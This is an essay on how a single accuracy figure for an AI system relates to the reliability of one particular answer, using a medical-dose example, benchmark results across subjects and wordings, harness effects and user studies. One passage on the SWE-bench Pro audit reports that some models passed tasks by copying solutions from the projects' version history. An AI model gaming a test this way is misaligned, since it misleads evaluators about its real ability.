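# The Reference Class Problem in Judging an AI's Reliability on One Question

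## What does an AI's accuracy figure say about a single question?

The reference class problem arises when we use statistics to judge a single case. Every case belongs to many groups, the outcome of interest usually occurs at a different rate in each, and the statistics do not determine which rate applies. Suppose an insurer wants the chance that a particular 50-year-old smoker will live to 70. The records of all 50-year-olds give one answer, and the records of smokers give a lower one. If the smoker also runs marathons, the records of runners give yet another. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) is a standard modern treatment.

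Anyone who reads an answer from an AI system faces the same difficulty. Developers publish the share of a large set of test questions that their system got right, but the reader wants to know how probable it is that this one answer is right.

Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has kidney disease. She asks a medical assistant, in her own words, how much of a common painkiller he can take in a day, and the assistant names a dose. All she knows about its record is that the developer reports it answered 93% of 10,000 test questions correctly. (The assistant and its numbers are invented.) Her position is ordinary. Most evaluation methods for language models yield only a single accuracy score, according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026)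 cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

The 93% is the assistant's overall accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct over a whole test set or over all use. The woman's credence in the dose is her degree of belief that it is right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deference means setting that credence by the source's reliability, so an answer from a source that is right 93% of the time gets a credence of 0.93. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) distinguishes deference in which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons from deference in which the output joins them as one reason among others. The woman has no view of her own about the dose, so both kinds of deference give her the same credence, based only on the reliability figure.

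Going from "93% of answers are correct" to "this answer has a 0.93 probability of being correct" is called direct inference. It uses the frequency in a class as the probability for one member of it. *Three Problems of Direct Inference* (Thorn, 2007) gives the example of Joe, an American male. Given that 2% of American males are doctors, one may conclude, in appropriate circumstances, that the probability that Joe is a doctor is 0.02. American males are the reference class, the set of cases to which Joe belongs and whose rate supplies the estimate. Whether the conclusion is reasonable depends heavily on what else is known about Joe. If he is seen carrying a stethoscope through a hospital ward, 0.02 is far too low an estimate for him, even though the rate among American males is still 2%.

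### Why the 93% does not carry over

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define accuracy as the probability that a system correctly labels a case drawn at random from a given distribution, which is like a pool containing different kinds of cases in fixed proportions. If the developer draws the test questions at random from that pool, and has never used them to choose between versions of the system, the success rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future draws. A large test also makes the estimate precise, so if the system gets 9,300 of 10,000 questions right, the margin of error is about half a percentage point.

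The woman's question can fall short of these conditions in two ways. First, it may come from a different pool, for instance if clinicians wrote most of the test questions and most of the people who use the assistant at home are laypeople. Grote and colleagues point out that the theory gives no guarantee once the pool changes. Second, even if the pools matched, she could not treat her question as a random draw. The 93% is guaranteed only for someone who knows nothing about a question except that it came from the pool, and she knows that hers is about a dose, was worded by a layperson and concerns a kidney patient.

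Now suppose that the developer releases the full results and somebody sorts them.

| Reference class | Questions | Correct | Share correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 10,000 | 9,300 | 93% | 92.5% to 93.5% |
| Questions about drug doses | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | 86% to 90% |
| Questions in a layperson's words | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 78% to 82% |
| Dose questions in a layperson's words | 200 | 150 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
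| Dose questions in a layperson's words about kidney disease | 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

Her question belongs to all five classes. Dose questions and lay-worded questions share 200 members, but neither class contains the other, so nobody can decide between 88% and 80% by picking the narrower class. She wants to know the assistant's local reliability, which is the share of correct answers over cases similar to hers. The table offers several candidates for that figure, depending on how similar the cases must be.

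Using the 93% ignores differences that are already in the table. The assistant got 7,700 of the 8,000 professionally worded questions right (96%) and 80% of the lay-worded ones. The 93% is an average of these two rates, weighted by the mix of questions that the makers of the test chose. If laypeople had written four-fifths of the questions instead of one-fifth, the assistant would have scored 83% with the same accuracy on each kind. A user with a credence of 0.93 in each answer to the 200 lay-worded dose questions would expect 14 errors, but there were 50.

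Checking calibration over the whole test would not reveal this. An assistant is calibrated if x% of the answers it gives with x% confidence are correct. An assistant that gave every answer with 93% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this test overall, but overconfident by 18 points on lay-worded dose questions.

So why not go straight to the bottom row, which fits her question best? Because it holds almost no evidence. One more correct answer would have made the figure 70%, and one fewer 50%. The Wilson interval puts a size on this uncertainty. For k correct answers out of n, with p̂ = k/n, its two ends are

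$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

*CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, uses this formula for its error bars with z = 1.645, the value for 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and six right answers out of ten give an interval from 31% to 83%. The "95%" describes the method. Over many repeated tests of the same size, roughly 95% of the intervals it produces would contain the true rate.

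Ten results still provide some evidence. If the true rate for this class were 93%, the assistant would get six or fewer right only about four times in a thousand. If it were 75%, the rate for lay-worded dose questions in general, the assistant would score that low more than one time in five. The ten kidney questions are therefore evidence that the headline figure is too high for this class, provided that nobody chose them because they had gone badly, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 75%.

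With only ten questions, the choice of interval matters. The textbook method, the Wald interval, extends a margin based on the normal curve to either side of the observed rate. For 30 cases and a success rate of 88%, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a Wald interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. Had the assistant got all ten kidney questions right, the Wald interval would have been a single point at 100%, wrongly leaving no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would have run from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals of the Wald type contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues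 recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which for six out of ten gives nearly the same range if one starts with every rate equally likely. Arawjo is stricter and built the evalstats software to report no statistics below 15 cases, which is more than the kidney class has.

### Relevance, scarcity and placement

Three things keep the woman from knowing the right number, and they are easy to confuse because they have the same result.

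Someone must also decide which classes are relevant. The table sorts questions by subject, wording and disease, but it could equally sort them by drug name, patient age or question length. Even sorting by first letter would produce slightly different rates, by chance. "Lay wording" is a crude class that covers many ways of asking. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), accuracy on a benchmark's original wording is one point within a wide range of results for the same question, and models with nearly equal accuracy can differ considerably in how often they succeed across rewordings. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing among classes but dispute whether any of them is correct.

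Even if she knew for certain that lay-worded dose questions about kidney disease were the right class, she would have only ten results. Estimating a rate near 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 questions, and each further distinction leaves fewer questions in the class. Ten yes-or-no distinctions that each halve the pool would reduce 10,000 questions to about ten. Statisticians can partly correct for this with shrinkage, which moves the estimate for a small class towards the rate of a larger class that contains it.

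Even a perfect table of rates would help her only if she could find her own row in it. If she doesn't know that her father's kidneys are impaired, or that this matters for painkillers, she will read off 75% without suspecting a mistake. Lange holds that a user should withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain. That is sensible, but it requires the user to know where the domain ends, and laypeople are often unsure. An out-of-distribution question, one unlike those in the system's training and tests, can look routine to the person asking it.

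### Why a general-purpose assistant is harder to judge

These problems are milder for a system with one job, such as software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays at a single hospital. Every input is the same kind of image. The staff can list most of the differences likely to matter, such as the scanner and the patient's age, and they can test the software on a few thousand of the hospital's own images. The operator also knows which scanner took each image. But the staff may still miss a difference that matters. Grote and colleagues mention models that classified disease using annotations in the margins of medical images, which few people would have thought to list.

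A general-purpose assistant receives questions about drug doses and taxes, and requests for poems, through the same text box. Nobody can list the relevant classes in advance, because users keep inventing new ones. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that benchmark authors now offer their scores as evidence for safety and regulatory decisions across this range of uses, and that users hesitate to rely on the scores. The study analysed 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can fail.

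The same breadth leaves less data in each class. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test that at the time had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They also argue that results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution, so a large test overall does not make the figure for a sub-task precise. A developer can report a margin of half a point on the total and still have almost no evidence about accuracy on kidney doses.

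I would guess that the biggest difficulty in placing a question in a reference class is that people have conversations with these systems, and a conversation is a different kind of case from a test question.

 

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through ten medical scenarios, most of them with the help of a language model. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly, but in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, when talking with participants. This drop is relevant to how far to believe the assistant. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the information. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer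 than 34.5% of cases, but this further drop has little bearing on how far to believe the assistant, since it arose when people failed to take up what the model had told them.

The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are long out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The more durable finding is that the models' scores on exam-style questions, which Bean and colleagues set on the same topics as the scenarios, were largely uncorrelated with performance in conversation. With only ten scenarios the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a user who had looked up the model's accuracy on her exact topic would have learned little about her own exchange. When two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down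 in a dark room.

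## How much does an AI's accuracy vary with subject, wording and unfamiliarity?

The hypothetical medical assistant was right 93% of the time overall, but 75% of the time on dose questions phrased in a layperson's words. Tests of real systems from 2025 and 2026 found gaps that large and larger. Some of these gaps are well supported, but others are based on only a few questions, and some reverse when researchers use a different test.

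### Subject

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, without search tools, on 6,000 hard factual questions. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, and no model did best in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Someone who chooses a model by its overall rank may therefore choose the wrong one for a legal or medical question.

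These results are less useful for deciding how far to believe a particular answer. Jackson and colleagues show each domain's results on a scale from the worst model to the best, so readers can compare models on health questions but can't tell whether any one model is better at health than at law. Outsiders cannot easily work this out from the public part of the test, which has 600 questions, or about 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for results by domain.

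Unscaled scores have appeared for programming languages, but only second-hand. *AA-Omniscience Benchmark*, a post on the news aggregator Aigazine, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56 on JavaScript questions and 34 on Python questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50 on JavaScript and 56 on Python. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the numbers are correct, even "software engineering" is too broad a class for judging an answer about Python.

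Accuracy also depends on how one counts the questions that a model declined to answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 short factual questions. GPT-4o got 34.4% of them right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question and was right on 35.5% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third and was right on 54.1% of those. Someone who has an answer already knows that the model attempted her question, so the accuracy on attempted questions applies to her, and Claude Opus 4 ranks higher on that measure. The order also reverses in AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of all questions right and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%, but among the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about 44% of GPT-5's and 54% of Claude's were right.

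*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results on 305 multiple-choice questions, with an average accuracy of 81% for labour law and 71% for procedural and administrative law. These averages combine models that performed quite differently across areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 90.5% overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85% or more in most areas, while some weaker models scored close to chance in the hardest ones. The area of law a question belongs to therefore matters little when judging the reliability of a leading model, but it can matter a great deal for a weak one.

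*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with human candidates in Indian law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the past top scorers on all four objective exams. Five graders, who weren't told which papers came from a model, also marked written papers for the Advocate-on-Record exam, which qualifies lawyers to file cases in India's Supreme Court. On advocacy and ethics, Gemini and the human candidates both averaged about 72 marks. On practice and procedure, Gemini averaged 68 and the humans 82. The graders' marks for the human procedure papers ranged from 69 to 98, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but procedure was a weak area in both countries.

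Accuracy varies most widely, and most confusingly, in medicine. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the average diagnostic score was highest in neurology, at 0.949, and lowest in radiology, at 0.646. The 95% intervals are far apart (neurology's starts at 0.880 and radiology's ends at 0.680), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Yet in *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), most of the 13 models had their highest failure rates in neurology. The two tests used different models and different neurology questions, so a user who knows only that her question is about neurology cannot tell which result is relevant to it.

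Measuring accuracy by specialty also requires deciding which specialty each case belongs to. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 published cases in which the model had to interview the patient. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, assigned each case a single main specialty. A patient with lupus and failing kidneys belongs to both rheumatology and nephrology, but would count towards only one of them. Average accuracy was 26.9% in pulmonology, with 55 cases, and 36.1% in infectious diseases, with 236. For any single model, the margin of error on 55 cases is about 12 points either way, which is more than the difference between the two specialties.

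These tests often have few questions in each reference class. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports the accuracy of open models on Spain's medical residency exam, with between 10 and 119 questions per specialty, and notes that individual differences come down to a few questions. Some gaps are still large. In orthopaedics, the smallest model scored 49%, while the others scored 80% to 85%. Accuracy can also differ between sittings of the same exam. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* covers two sittings of an anaesthesiology exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score both times, with 85.8% on the first and 93.3% on the second.

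A medical label on a product is weak evidence of how reliable it is in a particular specialty. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B tuned for medicine, was less accurate than the untuned model in 13 of the 18 specialties on the Spanish exam. But in *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64% in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60% for proprietary general models.

### Wording

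Many failures of AI systems follow no boundary that people can see, unlike the boundary between a question about the heart and one about the skin. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this in 2024. Researchers who ran a field experiment with consultants had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023. The Indian Express quotes Karpathy's description of systems that do some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others, where "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. Here, "jagged capability" means performance that differs sharply between tasks that look alike to people.

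The best-known example comes from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. According to The Indian Express, this happened a few months after systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone planning to rely on a chatbot would not have predicted this mistake from the Olympiad results.

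A version about a car wash then spread online, and the company Opper ran it on 53 models. felix089, who ran the test, reports in the forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 11 models correctly said "drive" on a single run. He then ran each model ten times with the same prompt, and only five of the 11 were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong all ten times.

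GPT-5's seven out of ten shows that a model's reliability can lie between 0 and 1 even when the reference class contains only one question in one fixed wording. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce either answer. A user who asks once cannot tell from the answer how often the other would have appeared.

People also get this question wrong. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* includes a survey in which 10,000 people chose between the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. That is about GPT-5's rate and higher than the rate of 48 of the 53 models. This result weakens the claim that most people would find the question laughably simple. Some people may have answered carelessly, and the survey provides no way to tell this from misunderstanding.

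Newer models did somewhat better but were still unreliable. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 said to walk and 12 said to drive. A small change in wording may matter a great deal. In a separate poll from the same source, all six models answered correctly when the question ended with "or take my car" instead of "or drive". Six models are too few to establish much, and they were not the same set as the 35, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

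One of those six correct answers came from Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, and its explanation referred to "the AI car wash test". Once a trick question is famous, a model can get it right by recognising it. A correct answer from a current model would therefore be poor evidence that it can handle a similar question that nobody has written about yet. These polls predate GPT-6 Astra and do not show how it or other models from the autumn of 2026 would answer.

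The car question is anecdotal evidence, even though 53 models were tested on it. Systematic evidence comes from the earlier finding that rewording can affect models with nearly equal scores very differently. If a model's answers change easily with the wording, its user should give less weight to the published figure, since nobody tested her wording.

### Set-up

A model runs inside other software that passes it the question, controls how much of the conversation it receives, and may give it tools such as a search engine. Testers call this software a harness, and the same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

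The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, so it is not a share of correct answers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize also published the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

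| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline figures come from different reasoning-effort settings; when both harnesses use the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. Reasoning effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter, so no fixed correction would convert a score from one harness into a score for the other.

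OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of long games. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the general point.

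Which of the two figures is more relevant depends on what it is used for. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all developers' models alike, which makes sense for comparing models. OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and these are the more relevant class for someone who uses those products. Comparing a figure from one setup with a figure from the other is misleading. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

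Search tools can matter just as much for ordinary questions. The best model in Haas and colleagues' test got 55.3% of the 1,000 factual questions right from memory, while models with tools came close to a perfect score. A published figure for models without tools is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy with tools, and vice versa. The reliability that matters to the woman asking about painkillers depends on whether the assistant looked up the dose or produced it from memory, and she may not have noticed which it did.

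### Unfamiliar cases

Now suppose the father's kidney disease were one that few doctors had ever treated. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested models on such cases. They began with 53,617 freely available case reports, which doctors publish when an illness or its treatment is unusual, and kept recent ones that other articles had seldom cited. GPT-5.2 turned a sample of these into questions about the next step in the patient's care. Claude 4 Opus then changed incidental details, such as the patient's age, so no question matched its source exactly. After physicians reviewed the questions, 639 remained.

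GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly, and the best specialised medical model answered 42%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 relevant case reports to read with each question, its score rose to as much as 82%. Those reports came from a collection that included the sources of the questions, so the 82% applies to cases where somebody has already published a close match. Accuracy could be much lower for a patient unlike any in the literature.

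Leading models score above 95% on some medical licensing exams, and part of the drop to 56% must come from the form of the test rather than the rarity of the cases. Licensing exams offer a choice of answers, while Lee and colleagues required free text and counted an answer as wrong if it mentioned the right procedure without making it the main recommendation. They had no matching set of common cases for comparison. GPT-5.2 also graded all the answers, including its own, though physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of 100 grades.

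To tell whether a case is out-of-distribution, one has to know what the system was trained on. A hospital that trains its own X-ray software can compare a new image with the old ones. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for a leading general-purpose model, because developers do not publish the training data. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for this check, each of which can be misleading.

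Rarity is one substitute for unfamiliarity, but a rare case may not be new to the model. The reports behind the 639 questions were all online, and GPT-5.2 may have trained on many of them. Another substitute is the date a fact became public. In AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information from 2025, so nearly all the facts had been available for training. The best models still got only 39% of the questions right, which suggests that a fact can be in the training data and still be unfamiliar to the model in practice.

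ARC Prize built games that people had never seen before. In the spring of 2026, The Indian Express reported that untrained people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems had mastered none. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the less favourable of two harnesses, and with the other it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that AI systems will generally fail on new problems. The result is limited, however, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, as ARC Prize itself points out. Outsiders also cannot tell how much Astra practised on similar games during training.

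Even with access to the training data, one would still have to decide how a question must resemble the training examples to count as familiar. The car question uses only common words, and questions about whether to walk or drive a short distance are also common, but it is unusual for the object to be moved to be the car itself. The question is therefore familiar in topic and vocabulary but may be unfamiliar in the reasoning it requires. Choosing a measure of similarity is the same problem as choosing a reference class, so calling a question "out-of-distribution" does not solve it.

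The opposite mistake is to treat a question as new when it was in the model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the test "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems had appeared in training data. A high score on such a test can come partly from memorized solutions, which do not carry over to a user's own program.

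### Faulty test questions

These figures are accurate only if the answer key is right. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) broken, while a group of experienced software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). In a separate audit, posted on the forum LessWrong as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one programmer judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The estimates differ because the auditors used different standards, but even the lowest is large enough to affect measured accuracy.

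The faults both lower and raise scores. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, such as a particular name for a piece of code, and so reject good solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out for any particular model.

The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but the automated review found that fault in only about 30 tasks. To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have met requirements that the description left out or got wrong, either by a lucky guess or because it had seen the solution. The Decoder's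 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own version history.

Factual tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. When Haas and colleagues revised an older set of 1,218 questions, they removed 145 because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also replaced single numbers in the answer key with acceptable ranges. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the remaining 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. The researchers then dropped questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6. The final score therefore depends partly on how hard the researchers wanted the test to be.

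Faulty test items are a particular problem when comparing subjects. If one subject has more ambiguous questions or a worse answer key than another, a model will seem less reliable there even when it is equally good at both. This matters most for the best models, because when a model gets 97% of a test right, a few mistakes in the key can account for much of the remaining 3%.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

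Average scores have risen quickly. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in late 2025, and Artificial Analysis' updated results page, *AA-Omniscience*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% in September 2026. If accuracy rose to nearly 100% for every subject, wording and kind of case, the choice of reference class would hardly matter. Some of the evidence suggests such a trend.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Japan's national medical exam, and all four scored above 95%. The models were still less accurate on questions with images, clinical questions and difficult questions, but the drop was much smaller than in earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 95% even on the kinds of question where earlier models did worse, while Grok-4's accuracy varied more between kinds of question.

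In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, ChatGPT-4 answered 85.5% of the theoretical questions on a Polish cardiology exam correctly but only 69.0% of the clinical ones, a gap of more than 16 points. ChatGPT-5 got 77.6% of the clinical questions right, and its overall score of 79.2% implies about 81% on the theoretical ones. The gap had almost closed, although the overall score had risen by less than two points. However, each of these changes amounts to only a few questions, and other exams of this kind are too short to confirm them. *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* found no significant difference between clinical and theoretical questions in endocrinology, but with only 119 questions, a gap would have needed to be around 15 points to be significant.

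Comparisons between strong and weak models of the same period also suggest that stronger models are more even across subjects. The leading models were the most even across Colombian law, and in *MEDSYN* the proprietary models were the most balanced across specialties, apart from a weakness in obstetrics, gynaecology and paediatrics. In *Hx2Dx*, GLM 5.3 Flash stayed above 42% in every specialty, while the three weakest models fell below 20% in most of them. GLM's lowest score, about 42%, shows that a fairly even model can still be wrong very often.

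Other recent tests find that large gaps remain. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which allowed each model 12 turns of conversation with a simulated patient, performance often varied at least as much between specialties as between model families. Improvements in general ability did not carry over evenly to all specialties. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to keep its questions out of training data, found that models did consistently better in common fields such as gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in specialised surgical fields, and attributes this to the amount of training material on each. If that explanation is right, rare subjects will tend to lag behind common ones for as long as models learn mainly from what people have written. The economist Joshua Gans has also proposed a theoretical model in which unevenness persists as AI systems are scaled up.

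The two sets of findings can be reconciled because they come from different kinds of test. Small gaps appear mostly on exams where the models score near the top, which leaves little room for a gap. Large gaps appear on tests that are harder and often newer. Researchers also retire tests once models do well on them, so the hard tests in use always contain the kinds of question on which models still fail. A user can expect fairly even performance from the best current models on questions that resemble a licensing exam, but not on questions that resemble the harder tests. Bean and colleagues' trial also suggested that talking with an assistant is not much like sitting an exam.

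A shrinking gap in percentage points can also hide a growing difference in the relative risk of error. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 98% accuracy on common questions and from 60% to 92% on rare ones. The gap falls from 20 points to 6, but the model goes from being wrong twice as often on rare questions to being wrong four times as often. A user's credence should rise for both kinds of question, but whether a question is common or rare is now a better guide to where the remaining errors are.

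The smaller a class of questions is, the less a high overall average guarantees about accuracy within it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2% overall on a test in Japan. In a subject that makes up a tenth of such a test, its accuracy must be at least 72%, even if all its errors are in that subject. In a subject that makes up 2% of the questions, the model could have got every one wrong.

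## Can users tell which questions an AI gets wrong?

Uneven accuracy would do less harm if users could tell where it was low. The woman asking about painkillers might then trust the assistant on what kidneys do and doubt it on the dose, without a table of test results. She could learn from earlier answers which kinds of questions the assistant answers well, or she could notice that this particular answer seems wrong. Researchers have tested both skills and found that most people have little of either.

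### Learning from earlier answers

We judge other people's knowledge from small samples, and we're usually right. Someone who solves university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, because people learn arithmetic first. Users reason about AI the same way. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

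People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on an easy task as strong evidence that it is bad overall, and its success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good overall. Either inference can be wrong when capability is jagged. For example, someone who judged AI by the car wash question would have underrated its ability at mathematics. Judging AI this way can therefore lead people to use it too little as well as too much.

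The habit extends to tasks with no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the largest study of how people generalise from single answers. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these responses, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. They then trained BERT, a small language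 model, to predict when people would change their estimate. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues use these data to argue that a more capable model can be worse for its users. They compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well on any fixed test. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will reasonably trust it with single-variable ones too. If she asks it equal numbers of all three kinds, it will be right two-thirds of the time, whereas the arithmetic model will always be right if she uses it only for arithmetic. The questions she chooses to ask form their own reference class, and the published accuracy doesn't measure how well the model does on that class.

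To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models against people's expectations. For each question they set y = 1 if the model answered correctly and y = 0 if it did not. With b as the user's belief that the answer would be right, the score is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

averaged over questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α says how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer. With α = 1, right and wrong answers count equally, which suits someone who would use the model whenever she thought it more than 50% likely to be right. With α = 99, the score suits someone who would insist on 99%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

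This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs came from BERT's imitation of the survey respondents, and nobody in the study decided whether to use GPT-4. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means that the simulated users gave those answers, on average, about a 60% chance of being correct, which is too low for someone who demanded 99% to rely on them.

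The mechanism is still plausible, because a better model gives more right answers, and each one can raise a user's expectations on questions where the model will fail. But the survey used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones.

### Spotting a wrong answer

A user who has little idea which questions a system answers well might still recognise a bad answer on reading it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these judgements with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

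The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
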